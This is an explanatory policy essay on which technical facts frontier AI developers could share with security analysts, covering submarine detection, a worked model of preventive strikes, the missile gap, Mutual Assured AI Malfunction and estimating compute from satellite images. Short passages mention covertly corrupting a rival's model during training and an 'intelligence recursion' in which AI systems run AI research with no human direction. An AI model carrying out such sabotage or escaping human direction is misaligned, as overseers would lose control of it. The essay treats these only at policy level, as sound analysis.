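# What technical information frontier AI developers could share to support security analysis of AI risks

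## Why security analysts need facts from AI developers

Security analysts in governments, national laboratories, universities and institutes assess threats and the balance of power between states. Many now have to judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes war, or a pre-emptive attack, more likely. A few companies hold much of the evidence they need, including how much computing power their AI systems took to build, how those systems perform in tests, and what company staff already use them for. People working on AI policy have only recently begun to ask which of these facts would change analysts' minds and how companies could share them without helping a rival or an attacker.

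For example, the US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Their one mission is to stay hidden at sea with nuclear missiles, so that any state attacking the United States could expect retaliation. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025) quotes a 2018 Pentagon review that called such submarines on patrol "virtually undetectable" at the time. The Navy wants to order the last boat in fiscal year 2035, and Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy to receive first Columbia-class nuclear submarine in 2028* gives each boat a design life of 42 years. Ceder (2026), in *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*, reported a July order for five Columbia-class boats and nine attack submarines. Gossrow (2026), in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*, reported in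 November that the lead boat was back on track after being at risk of delay.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, motivate their argument by supposing that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before. Ten years at that rate would bring a century of progress at the old rate, so the sensors of 2040 would be those that planners had expected around 2130. The last Columbia-class submarine, entering service in the early 2040s, would retire in the early to mid 2080s. Before its first patrol, submarine detection would already be nearly fifty years ahead of the level planners had expected by its retirement.

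The tenfold figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured anything like it. Pruet and colleagues outline how part of it could happen. Superconducting sensors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, and they would be easier to deploy if they worked at higher temperatures. Generative AI has shown some promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though no one had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared.

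There are also good reasons to doubt that better sensors would let an attacker prevent nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon gives them in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from the research institute RAND. An attacker would have to find and destroy several submarines at once, along with bombers and mobile launchers, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender can deploy more decoys. It could even station missile submarines in Lake Superior, out of reach of anti-submarine forces, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

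Fearon's argument concerns what an attacker could do with better sensors. It does not address how fast the sensors will improve, and analysts soon run out of public evidence on that question. Naval laboratories know more about oceans, hulls and decoys than any AI company does, but they do not know whether the best AI models shorten a real materials science project by 10% or 90%, how much computing power that speedup requires, or whether an unreleased model already provides it.

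### The terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. Developers disclose this figure less often than they once did. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the largest models of early 2026 used more than ten billion times the training compute of the largest models of 2010. Inference compute is the computing power needed to run a finished model.

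For the submarine case, inference compute may be the more informative figure. Since autumn 2024, developers have offered models that reason at length before they answer, and these models can do some tasks only when given enough computing power. The same model can therefore be much more useful to a state with very large data centres than to one with a few racks of chips. A quick test that uses little compute can also miss what the model could do for an owner willing to spend more on compute.

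Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, judges that leading companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their work. A thief would be limited mainly by the computing power it had to adapt and run what it stole. So an analyst who is told only which country built the best model doesn't know much about who will be able to use it.

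Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. A model could speed up the company's research for months while outsiders still judged the state of the art by an older product.

In the study of war, deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack. A state can do this by making an attack look likely to fail (denial) or by threatening harm that would outweigh the gains (punishment). Hidden missile submarines deter by punishment. Strategic stability exists when no state sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to arm. The submarines support it as long as everyone believes a first strike would miss them.

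### What the OpenAI paper asked and found

Pruet and colleagues based their paper on existing literature and interviews. They thank eighteen people for speaking with them, most of them former officials or leaders of national laboratories. Among them are Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy; Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center; H. R. McMaster, a former National Security Advisor; Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology; and Thom Mason, director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. A smaller group, including Neil Thompson of MIT, studies the economics of AI. None of the interviewees claimed to be able to predict how AI would change security or to know the best course of action.

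This is limited evidence of what the security community thinks. All eighteen participants come from American institutions. Neither the questions nor a tally of the answers was published, so a reader often cannot tell whether a view came from one person or a dozen.

The authors also have a stake in the subject. They wrote as OpenAI staff, although Pruet is a physicist who spent his career in the national laboratories and in government, according to Achiam in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*. OpenAI has described a research partnership with Los Alamos, and three of the interviewees help run that laboratory. A fourth is OpenAI's chief economist. These ties are a reason for care where the paper treats AI as a coming foundation of national power, since a company that sells AI gains if governments agree, but they don't make the paper's questions bad.

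Pruet and colleagues sort the effects of AI on relations between states into three pathways, and list twelve technical uncertainties under them.

One way AI could affect security is by changing deterrence and the projection of force. Open questions include when and how AI will speed up militarily significant science, and how far it will lower the resources needed for cyber, chemical or biological attacks. The paper examines the first question. Current defence plans are based on how fast science has advanced in the past, so a change of pace would put them in doubt. Expert opinion is too divided to settle the question. The paper quotes the chief executive of Microsoft, whose goal is to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. It also quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down if it makes good predictions from wrong theories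 and researchers therefore keep those theories for longer. In February 2026, the paper reported very few measurements that could decide between such views and called for large, careful studies of how frontier models affect research. Developers are well placed to help with these studies because they have the newest models first.

Another pathway concerns the resources on which national power depends. Analysts need to know whether a country with ten times its rival's AI computing power makes discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and how much computing and research it takes to reach an important threshold of capability. If the threshold requires far more than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China will reach it, and other states risk military irrelevance. If the threshold is low, small groups may be able to develop destabilising weapons. Analysts also need to know whether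 capability rises gradually or jumps as computing grows, because a jump gives the state that is behind more reason to strike early. Outsiders can roughly estimate how much computing power exists, but the companies training the models are the first to learn what capabilities a given amount produces.

The last pathway is states' ability to understand the competition they are in. Here the authors ask whether AI can infer protected information from unprotected information, and whether a data centre could produce significant discoveries with almost nothing for outsiders to observe. Their example of a secret that can be inferred is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered it years before academic researchers independently rediscovered it and published it. A sufficiently capable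 model might work out a secret weapons design in the same way, without any theft or spying.

Developers do not already have every fact that security analysts need. Testing whether a model can reconstruct a state secret requires both the model and someone cleared to know the secret, so neither a developer nor a defence ministry can run the test alone. Pruet and colleagues add that examining existing models gives little warning on its own, because some American secrets must be kept for fifty years or more. Analysts would therefore need information about future models.

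However, the paper does not say which measurements OpenAI or any other developer should share, with whom, how often, or under what protection. The closest it comes is suggesting two measures of a country's AI computing power that someone might track. Otherwise it recommends targeted research and wider collaboration, and mentions a conference series that OpenAI has started. Its list of uncertainties is a reasonable place to begin and would help analysts decide what to ask, but it does not give them any new right to answers.

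### The comparison with nuclear scientists

Pruet and colleagues defend the role of AI companies by comparing it to that of nuclear scientists in the Cold War, whose technical input was needed to understand deterrence and non-proliferation. They write that security in an age of powerful AI will similarly depend on better information from the AI laboratories. They seem right about the dependence. A strategist could not reason about surviving a first strike without knowing what a warhead would do to a missile silo, and had to learn that from people who understood warheads.

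The comparison fails because knowledge about AI is held by private firms that compete with one another. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, starts from the same fact and concludes that commercial incentives will probably have a large effect on how AI capabilities develop and spread. American nuclear weapons scientists worked in a programme that their government owned and funded, so officials with the right clearance could ask them questions and expect answers. Government is not the main funder of AI. Pruet and colleagues compare a Pentagon budget of about $140 billion for research, development and testing in 2025 with more than $100 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, and put spending on data centres at several times that sum. Information that a firm gives an analyst can also leak to a competitor, a risk that government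 weapons scientists did not face. Each firm can provide information only about its own models, so analysts need comparable answers from several firms.

Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also points out that missiles are visible and countable, whereas progress in AI lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Her account of the early nuclear years gives reason not to idealize that precedent. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union each had good technical advice from excellent physicists, yet they went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba deeply uncertain about what the other could or would do.

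### Whether information is what is missing

Some of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed think officials have heard enough about AI but have not taken it in, and need to use the systems themselves. "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap," said one unnamed interviewee. Danzig made a related point about armed forces, arguing that what AI does for a military depends mostly on whether the military can absorb it. He compared the present situation to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. In the same newsletter as Achiam, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, describes a "capability overhang", a gap between what AI systems can do and how institutions use them. She warns that governments that wait for certainty may lose time to competitors who learn by doing. OpenAI sells AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

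The objection is strong for a state's own forces, since no table of test results will teach a logistics staff to work with an AI model. It is weaker for war and pre-emption, where analysts must judge a rival's position and how AI is likely to develop. First-hand experience of today's product is little help with either. A visceral belief in AI, without figures to test it, could also lead a government to start a war over a threat that doesn't exist. Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on how fast it advances. A government that feared its rival was close to a disarming first strike might attack to prevent it, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

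Shanahan described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Using a current model for an afternoon is enough to disprove the arithmetic claim, but it doesn't show whether AI will speed up science twofold or tenfold. Planners who can't tell which to expect have an excuse to leave their plans unchanged. Pruet and colleagues suspect that this is already happening, and that the resulting calm is a "false stability".

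They weaken their own case when they write that settling when much more capable AI will arrive is not very important for the decision to act. They reason that the debate has narrowed to two years versus ten, and that both are short compared with the pace at which security institutions change. But the date matters a good deal for deciding what to do. For example, on the Navy's schedule, it will still have five of its twelve Columbia-class submarines left to order two years from now, but will have ordered all of them ten years from now.

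## How a technical fact changes a judgement of strategic stability

AI might force a government to decide whether to attack a rival's AI programme before the rival gains a decisive advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe a simple version with two states. The leading state can race ahead or sign an agreement that keeps the two roughly equal. The other state, which is permanently behind, can wait or try to cripple the leader's programme. The lagging state's best choice depends on a technical question, namely how capability grows as the leader adds computing power and research.

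People have argued for this kind of attack before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so fear of a rising rival does not lead to war by itself.

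### Gradual, abrupt and spiky gains

If capability improves gradually, the trailing state falls a little further behind each year. Waiting is better than attacking now, because an attack would bring it heavy losses to prevent a decline it could tolerate, and it can still attack later if the gap widens faster than expected. Pruet and colleagues add that a government's belief that it has time to respond is itself stabilising.

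If AI capabilities improve abruptly, the leading state might go from a modest advantage to a decisive one before the trailing state could react. The trailing state would then have no later chance to attack. If it expects the leader's victory to hurt more than an attack would, it has a reason to strike early, even if the leader has threatened nobody. It also can't count on the leader to slow down, because AI brings the leader non-military benefits.

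"Spiky" AI falls between these cases. It is extraordinary at a few narrow tasks, such as cybersecurity in Pruet and colleagues' example, and ordinary at the rest. Whether a spike favours waiting or striking depends on the task. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI weapon. Some would let a state subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure. Others would upend deterrence, such as sensors that can find submarines anywhere in the ocean. A nuclear-armed state could survive a rival's spike in cyber operations, so it has more reason to wait. A spike in submarine detection is close to the abrupt case. An analyst who saw only an average score across many tasks would miss this difference.

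According to Pruet and colleagues, models have so far tended to improve in mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, the first state to pass one important capability threshold will be the first to pass many, and a sudden gain in one capability could be an early sign of a general jump.

### A worked example

Pruet and colleagues note that game theory can formalize this argument, but they don't do the calculations. The numbers here are illustrative.

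Suppose a trailing state would lose 100 units if its rival abruptly gained a decisive lead. A strike would always prevent that loss, but would itself lose the state 20 units whether or not the lead would have been abrupt. If gains turn out to be gradual, the state loses nothing by waiting. If it assigns probability *p* to an abrupt lead, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking has the lower expected loss only if *p* is above 0.2.

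If the state believes there is a 0.3 probability of an abrupt lead, waiting has an expected loss of 30, so it strikes and takes a loss of 20. If it could learn for certain which kind of gains was coming before it chose, it would strike only in the 30% of cases with an abrupt lead, for an average loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6. Perfect information is therefore worth 20 − 6 = 14. It is worth most when the state is exactly undecided between striking and waiting, and less when the state is already fairly sure.

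| Belief in an abrupt lead | Best choice without more information | Expected cost of that choice | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Wait | 5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | Either | 20 | 16 |
| 0.3 | Strike | 20 | 14 |
| 0.5 | Strike | 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | Strike | 20 | 2 |

How much a piece of news surprises analysts is a poor guide to how much it matters. News that moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.4 does not change the decision, because the state would strike at either level. A smaller move, from 0.22 to 0.18, reverses the decision.

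Real evidence is also imperfect. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever kind of gains is coming. Starting from 0.3, a reassuring result lowers the belief to about 0.1 and the state waits, while an alarming result raises it to about 0.63 and the state strikes. The average loss is 13.6, so the test is worth 6.4, less than half of what certainty is worth. A test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a reassuring result leaves the belief at 0.22 and the state strikes either way. A developer that publishes weak evidence of slow progress may therefore not change a nervous rival's decision, even if the rival accepts the evidence as honest.

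### Strikes that fail and rivals that hit back

If a strike works only half the time, it prevents only half the expected loss, so the threshold for *p* doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If retaliation adds an expected cost of 20, the threshold doubles again, to 0.8. In general, a strike is worthwhile only if *p* times the chance that the strike works times the loss it would prevent exceeds the cost of the strike plus the expected cost of retaliation.

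Whether a piece of news changes a decision can depend on the other assumptions. If a strike works 45% of the time and nobody retaliates, the threshold for striking is about 0.44, so a fall in belief from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the decision from striking to waiting.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists ways a leader can make an attack less likely to succeed, including hardening its facilities, concealing them and building spares. He also warns that the victim of a covert attack may not know who carried it out, which weakens the threat of retaliation. Analysts need to judge both points, but they can learn little about either from a developer's test results.

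The loss of 100 is also disputable. Fearon concludes in the same collection that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, would leave nuclear deterrence in place, and that even a state with an exceptional defence industry would gain little power to coerce North Korea. If he is right, a rival's lead might do less harm than a strike, in which case no belief about the pace of AI would justify striking. Mueller adds that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then exploit their work, or might doubt that the US government could control what a private laboratory had built.

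A state can also adapt. Suppose that spending 10 on decoys, dispersal and better defences would cut the loss from 100 to 30. The expected loss, including that spending, is then 10 plus 30*p, which is the lowest of the options when p is between about 0.14 and 0.33. At 0.3 it is 19, against 20 for a strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

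The two sides may also estimate the chance of an abrupt lead differently. The leader's engineers might put it at 0.05 because they know their newest model was a disappointment, while the trailing state puts it at 0.3 and prepares to strike. The leader sees no danger and so no reason to reassure anyone. If it does notice the rival's fear, the situation may get worse. Jason Ross Arnold describes the resulting spiral in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to a breakthrough, so each has a reason to attack first. An accurate disclosure could stop this if the rival believed it.

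### False stability

Better information can make war more or less likely, depending on what a state already believes. In the original example, a state that starts with a probability of 0.3 that the lead is coming always attacks if it learns nothing more, but attacks only 30% of the time if it learns the truth. A state that starts at 0.1 never attacks if it learns nothing more, but if it learns the truth, it attacks in the 10% of cases where the lead is coming.

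Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that uncertainty, rather than capability, drives miscalculation. She would rather see a fast race to AGI, with enough published test results and other visible indicators for rivals to follow it, than a long and murky one. Her argument is strong for states that are more afraid than the facts justify, but much weaker for states that are calm only because they don't know the facts.

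The "false stability" that Pruet and colleagues suspect is this kind of calm, which comes from ignorance. Suppose two governments both put the chance of an abrupt lead at 0.1. One has good evidence, so next year's news will hardly change its estimate. The other has averaged the views of experts who disagree completely. Its estimate has a one-in-five chance of rising to 0.5 on next year's news and a four-in-five chance of falling to zero. Today both governments wait and look equally peaceful. But a single demonstration could bring the poorly informed one to the point of attack, after years it could have spent adapting.

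### The missile gap

Ignorance of a rival's capabilities can cause alarm as easily as calm. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence judged in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The expected Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

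The United States was in fact ahead. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, partly using photographs from the first US spy satellites, and the true number was even lower.

By then the fear had helped cause an American build-up. The Eisenhower administration sped up its missile programmes, Kennedy expanded them in 1961, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. The Air Force and many members of Congress wanted more missiles regardless of the estimate, and the build-up continued after it proved wrong. A correct figure is less likely to stop a programme that already has a budget and supporters.

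Photographs from U-2 spy planes gave Eisenhower reason to doubt the missile gap, but he kept the flights secret, so the public debate went on without that evidence. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a missile force that he didn't have, and American officials publicly exposed the bluff in October 1961. The finding that the Soviet force was smaller than claimed reassured Washington, but its exposure may have alarmed Moscow. Some historians count the exposure among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

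### Which facts are worth sharing

The worked example and the missile gap suggest that a fact is worth sharing with security analysts if it could change a decision, outsiders cannot estimate it well, and it stays true long enough for someone to use it.

The number of Soviet missiles was worth knowing because it bore directly on how many missiles the United States should order. Before satellites could photograph the launch sites, American analysts had only patchy evidence from a closed country. Launch sites take years to build, so a good photograph stayed useful for months.

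Many facts about AI will fail one part of the test. A small improvement on a benchmark that models already do well on will probably change no decision. Other facts add little to what outsiders can work out for themselves. In the example, a state that already has the test that is right 80% of the time gains only another 7.6 from certainty, compared with 14 for a state that starts with nothing. Facts about AI also go out of date quickly. A developer might truthfully report that its best model cannot do something, and three months later release one that can. For a navy that will be ordering submarines until 2035, the rate of improvement is more useful than any single score.

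Pruet and colleagues suggest that measuring a system's planning depth could matter a great deal. They define planning depth as the number of sequential decisions over which a system can reliably work out the consequences, given realistic limits on time, computing power and information quality. Some military situations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive at first and turn out badly only several steps later. They cite reorganising supply lines as a classic example.

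Suppose a trap can be detected only by looking eight steps ahead. An AI planner that looks six or seven steps ahead will fall into it, while one that looks eight steps ahead will avoid it and can set the same trap for an opponent with less foresight. So a steady increase in computing power could suddenly change what a military can do. Pruet and colleagues add that setting traps becomes a sensible gamble when success would bring a large gain and failure a moderate loss.

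This is an argument for measuring planning depth, but there is little evidence yet that the jump would happen. Pruet and colleagues give no measurements from real operations. The two works they cite describe a method for making language models search through several lines of reasoning and a behavioural model of how people think in games. The jump also depends on most traps lying at about the same depth. If some appear at the third step and others at the thirtieth, each gain in foresight would expose a few more, and the advantage would grow gradually.

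Planning depth is a candidate for sharing because it could clearly change a choice, and outsiders would struggle to estimate it because it varies with the computing power used for each decision. However, a better planning method could make any published figure obsolete. The developer would have to repeat the measurement with each new model, using realistic military problems that only a defence ministry can provide.

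### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on states seeing each other's AI progress. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which a nuclear attack would also have destroyed the attacker. MAIM concerns the race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that seeks sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, so it should hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the AI powers are already in this position.

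*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of possible actions that starts with espionage and moves up to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model while it trains. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. It argues that sabotage is fairly easy, because nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

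Easy sabotage has a drawback in the worked example. If a strike means a loss of 5 instead of 20, striking is the better choice at any belief above 0.05. At a belief of 0.3, this lowers the value of perfect information from 14 to 3.5. A state that can sabotage its rival with little loss therefore has little reason to check first whether the danger is real. The leader can't easily avoid an attack by behaving well, because even a small suspicion is enough to trigger one.

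Hendrycks and colleagues see the need to separate dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. They would begin with espionage and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Later, AI systems might inspect a site and report whether it complied without revealing any secrets.

Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers is the most direct attack on this part of the theory. He argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model built at relatively low cost. A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that the rival was racing to superintelligence. It might also miss a decisive new model design. Arnold adds that progress could come too fast for spies to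 follow, and that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions whether states could recognise the critical threshold in time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, states the requirement more precisely in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Countries must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project faster than a rival can secretly complete it. This is plausible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but much harder if a dangerous project needs only a little extra training on an existing model. Company security would also have to be weak enough for rival countries to see inside but strong enough to keep terrorists out.

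Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. It therefore has little to lose by continuing in the hope that its rival won't act.

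Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and his organisation funds. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They think agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce the danger. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. If a state carries on regardless, they say, protecting its project from sabotage would slow it down.

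Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the problem would exist without MAIM. But their answer doesn't refute Arnold's main point, since inspections can make the situation safer only if inspectors know what to look for. The activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human direction. They write that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Rivals can use that time only if they learn that the recursion has begun. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether people or AI systems are directing the research inside, but the developer's staff would know.

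## Facts about computing power

Outsiders can measure computing power better than any other part of AI development, because large numbers of chips need buildings, cooling and electricity. Rivals can photograph data centres from orbit, and many of the data centres' permits are public. Arnold's warning that data centres are an unreliable guide to progress is right about only some compute figures.

### Training compute

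Training compute helps an analyst judge who else could build a given model. Many governments and companies could pay for a few thousand chips, but very few could pay for a million. The formula is:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

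Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip reaches in 16-bit arithmetic. If they run at 35% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders have to guess at every term in an estimate of its training compute. Counting the chips at one site can miss part of a run. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect saying that no single cluster had enough compute for that model, so the company trained it across several. A chip's peak speed depends on its type and on how many bits it uses for each number; an H100 is about twice as fast with 8 bits as with 16. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose which hardware they used to train each model, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely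 Disclosed*.

Utilisation is the easiest term to guess. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50%, according to *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. If utilisation were the only unknown, the estimate for the example would fall between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If an analyst also lacked exact figures for the other terms, and knew only that the developer used 60,000 to 150,000 chips for 60 to 150 days in either 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, the estimate could be anywhere from about 9 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a 21-fold range.

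Epoch AI prefers to avoid the chip formula where it can and count the operations directly. For a standard language model, training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to correct it takes about four more. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model. From these figures, anyone can calculate a training compute of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

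Developers rarely publish either number for closed models. When they don't, analysts can estimate compute from test scores. Epoch AI fits a curve of scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate a closed model's compute from its scores. This works badly in the case analysts care about most, when a developer has found a much better training method, because the model will score well and the curve will overstate the compute used to train it.

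The institute labels its estimates by confidence. With 90% probability, "confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is still labeled "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

The largest training run on record in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Little evidence is available about the compute used to train the closed models of 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, uses an informed guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model, and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well. The error range for speculative estimates would put the true figure anywhere from less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute to about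 eighty times as much.

How much such errors matter depends on how far ahead someone is planning. Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model from Epoch AI in which AI doubles world productivity in three years if AGI needs a training run 2,500 times larger than any so far. Epoch AI finds that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a 2,500-fold increase takes almost five years. An error of a factor of 3 in today's figure moves the date of such a run by about eight months, and a factor of 31 moves it by about two years. Either error is tolerable for a navy planning for the 2040s, but not for a government that fears a decisive lead within a year.

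### From satellite photographs to chips

AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centres have rows of fans and chillers on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says this equipment is what makes big sites discoverable. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then divide the total by an allowance for other sources of heat to get the power that the computers draw.

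Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit that states the capacity in gallons of water per minute gives almost exactly the same answer. The method could in theory be wrong by a factor of two, but Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

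Converting power into a number of chips also requires guessing which generation of chip is installed. Epoch AI estimated 147 megawatts for each building at Stargate Abilene, an OpenAI site in Texas. With Epoch's default allowance for cooling and other overheads, about 105 megawatts of that reaches the computers. This would run either about 72,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or about 50,000 of its newer GB200 chips, which equal about 127,000 H100s in computing power. In this case, a wrong guess about the chip generation would distort the estimate of computing power more than a typical error in the power figure.

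Electricity use also understates the growth of computing power over time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that the power needed for frontier training runs doubles every year, while their compute grows about fourfold. Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer runs account for the difference.

The photographs don't cover everything. The database includes an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and most of its sites are in the United States. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts once mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts of power, far too much for the building. Even a perfect chip count often doesn't show which company is using the chips. The Federation of American Scientists says in *Tracking Hyperscale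 AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, so the work would be hard for another analyst to repeat.

The estimates are least certain where American analysts most need them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates the computing power smuggled into China at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, a more than fivefold range.

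### Plans for new capacity

Analysts can use planned capacity to estimate how much warning they will have before a company or country can attempt something much larger. Outsiders can often see two or three years ahead, because developers have to clear land and apply for permits long before they install chips. The Backlist page *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, includes a forecast that no data centre will have meaningfully more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

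Plans can change, though, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. Forecasts also depend on chips that have not been installed yet. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents to 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028, while the power for its computers rises only from 237 to 395 megawatts. Most of that growth would come from better chips, which permits and photographs cannot confirm in advance. The same page lists Google DeepMind as the likely user but marks this as speculative.

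A developer knows from its contracts how many chips of each type it expects and by what date. It could share this, along with how much of a new site it intends to use for training. Outsiders already have a rough picture of this for the American companies, which the disclosures would refine.

### How developers divide their chips

A developer can increase its computing power for research without building anything. If it cuts the share of its chips serving customers from half to a fifth and uses the others for research, its research computing power rises by 60%, but satellite images would show no change. Analysts therefore need to know how much computing power goes to serving customers, to experiments, and to the two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then improves and shapes what it can do, now largely through reinforcement learning,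 which rewards the model for correct answers found by trial and error.

Outsiders can estimate the total that each developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
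| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

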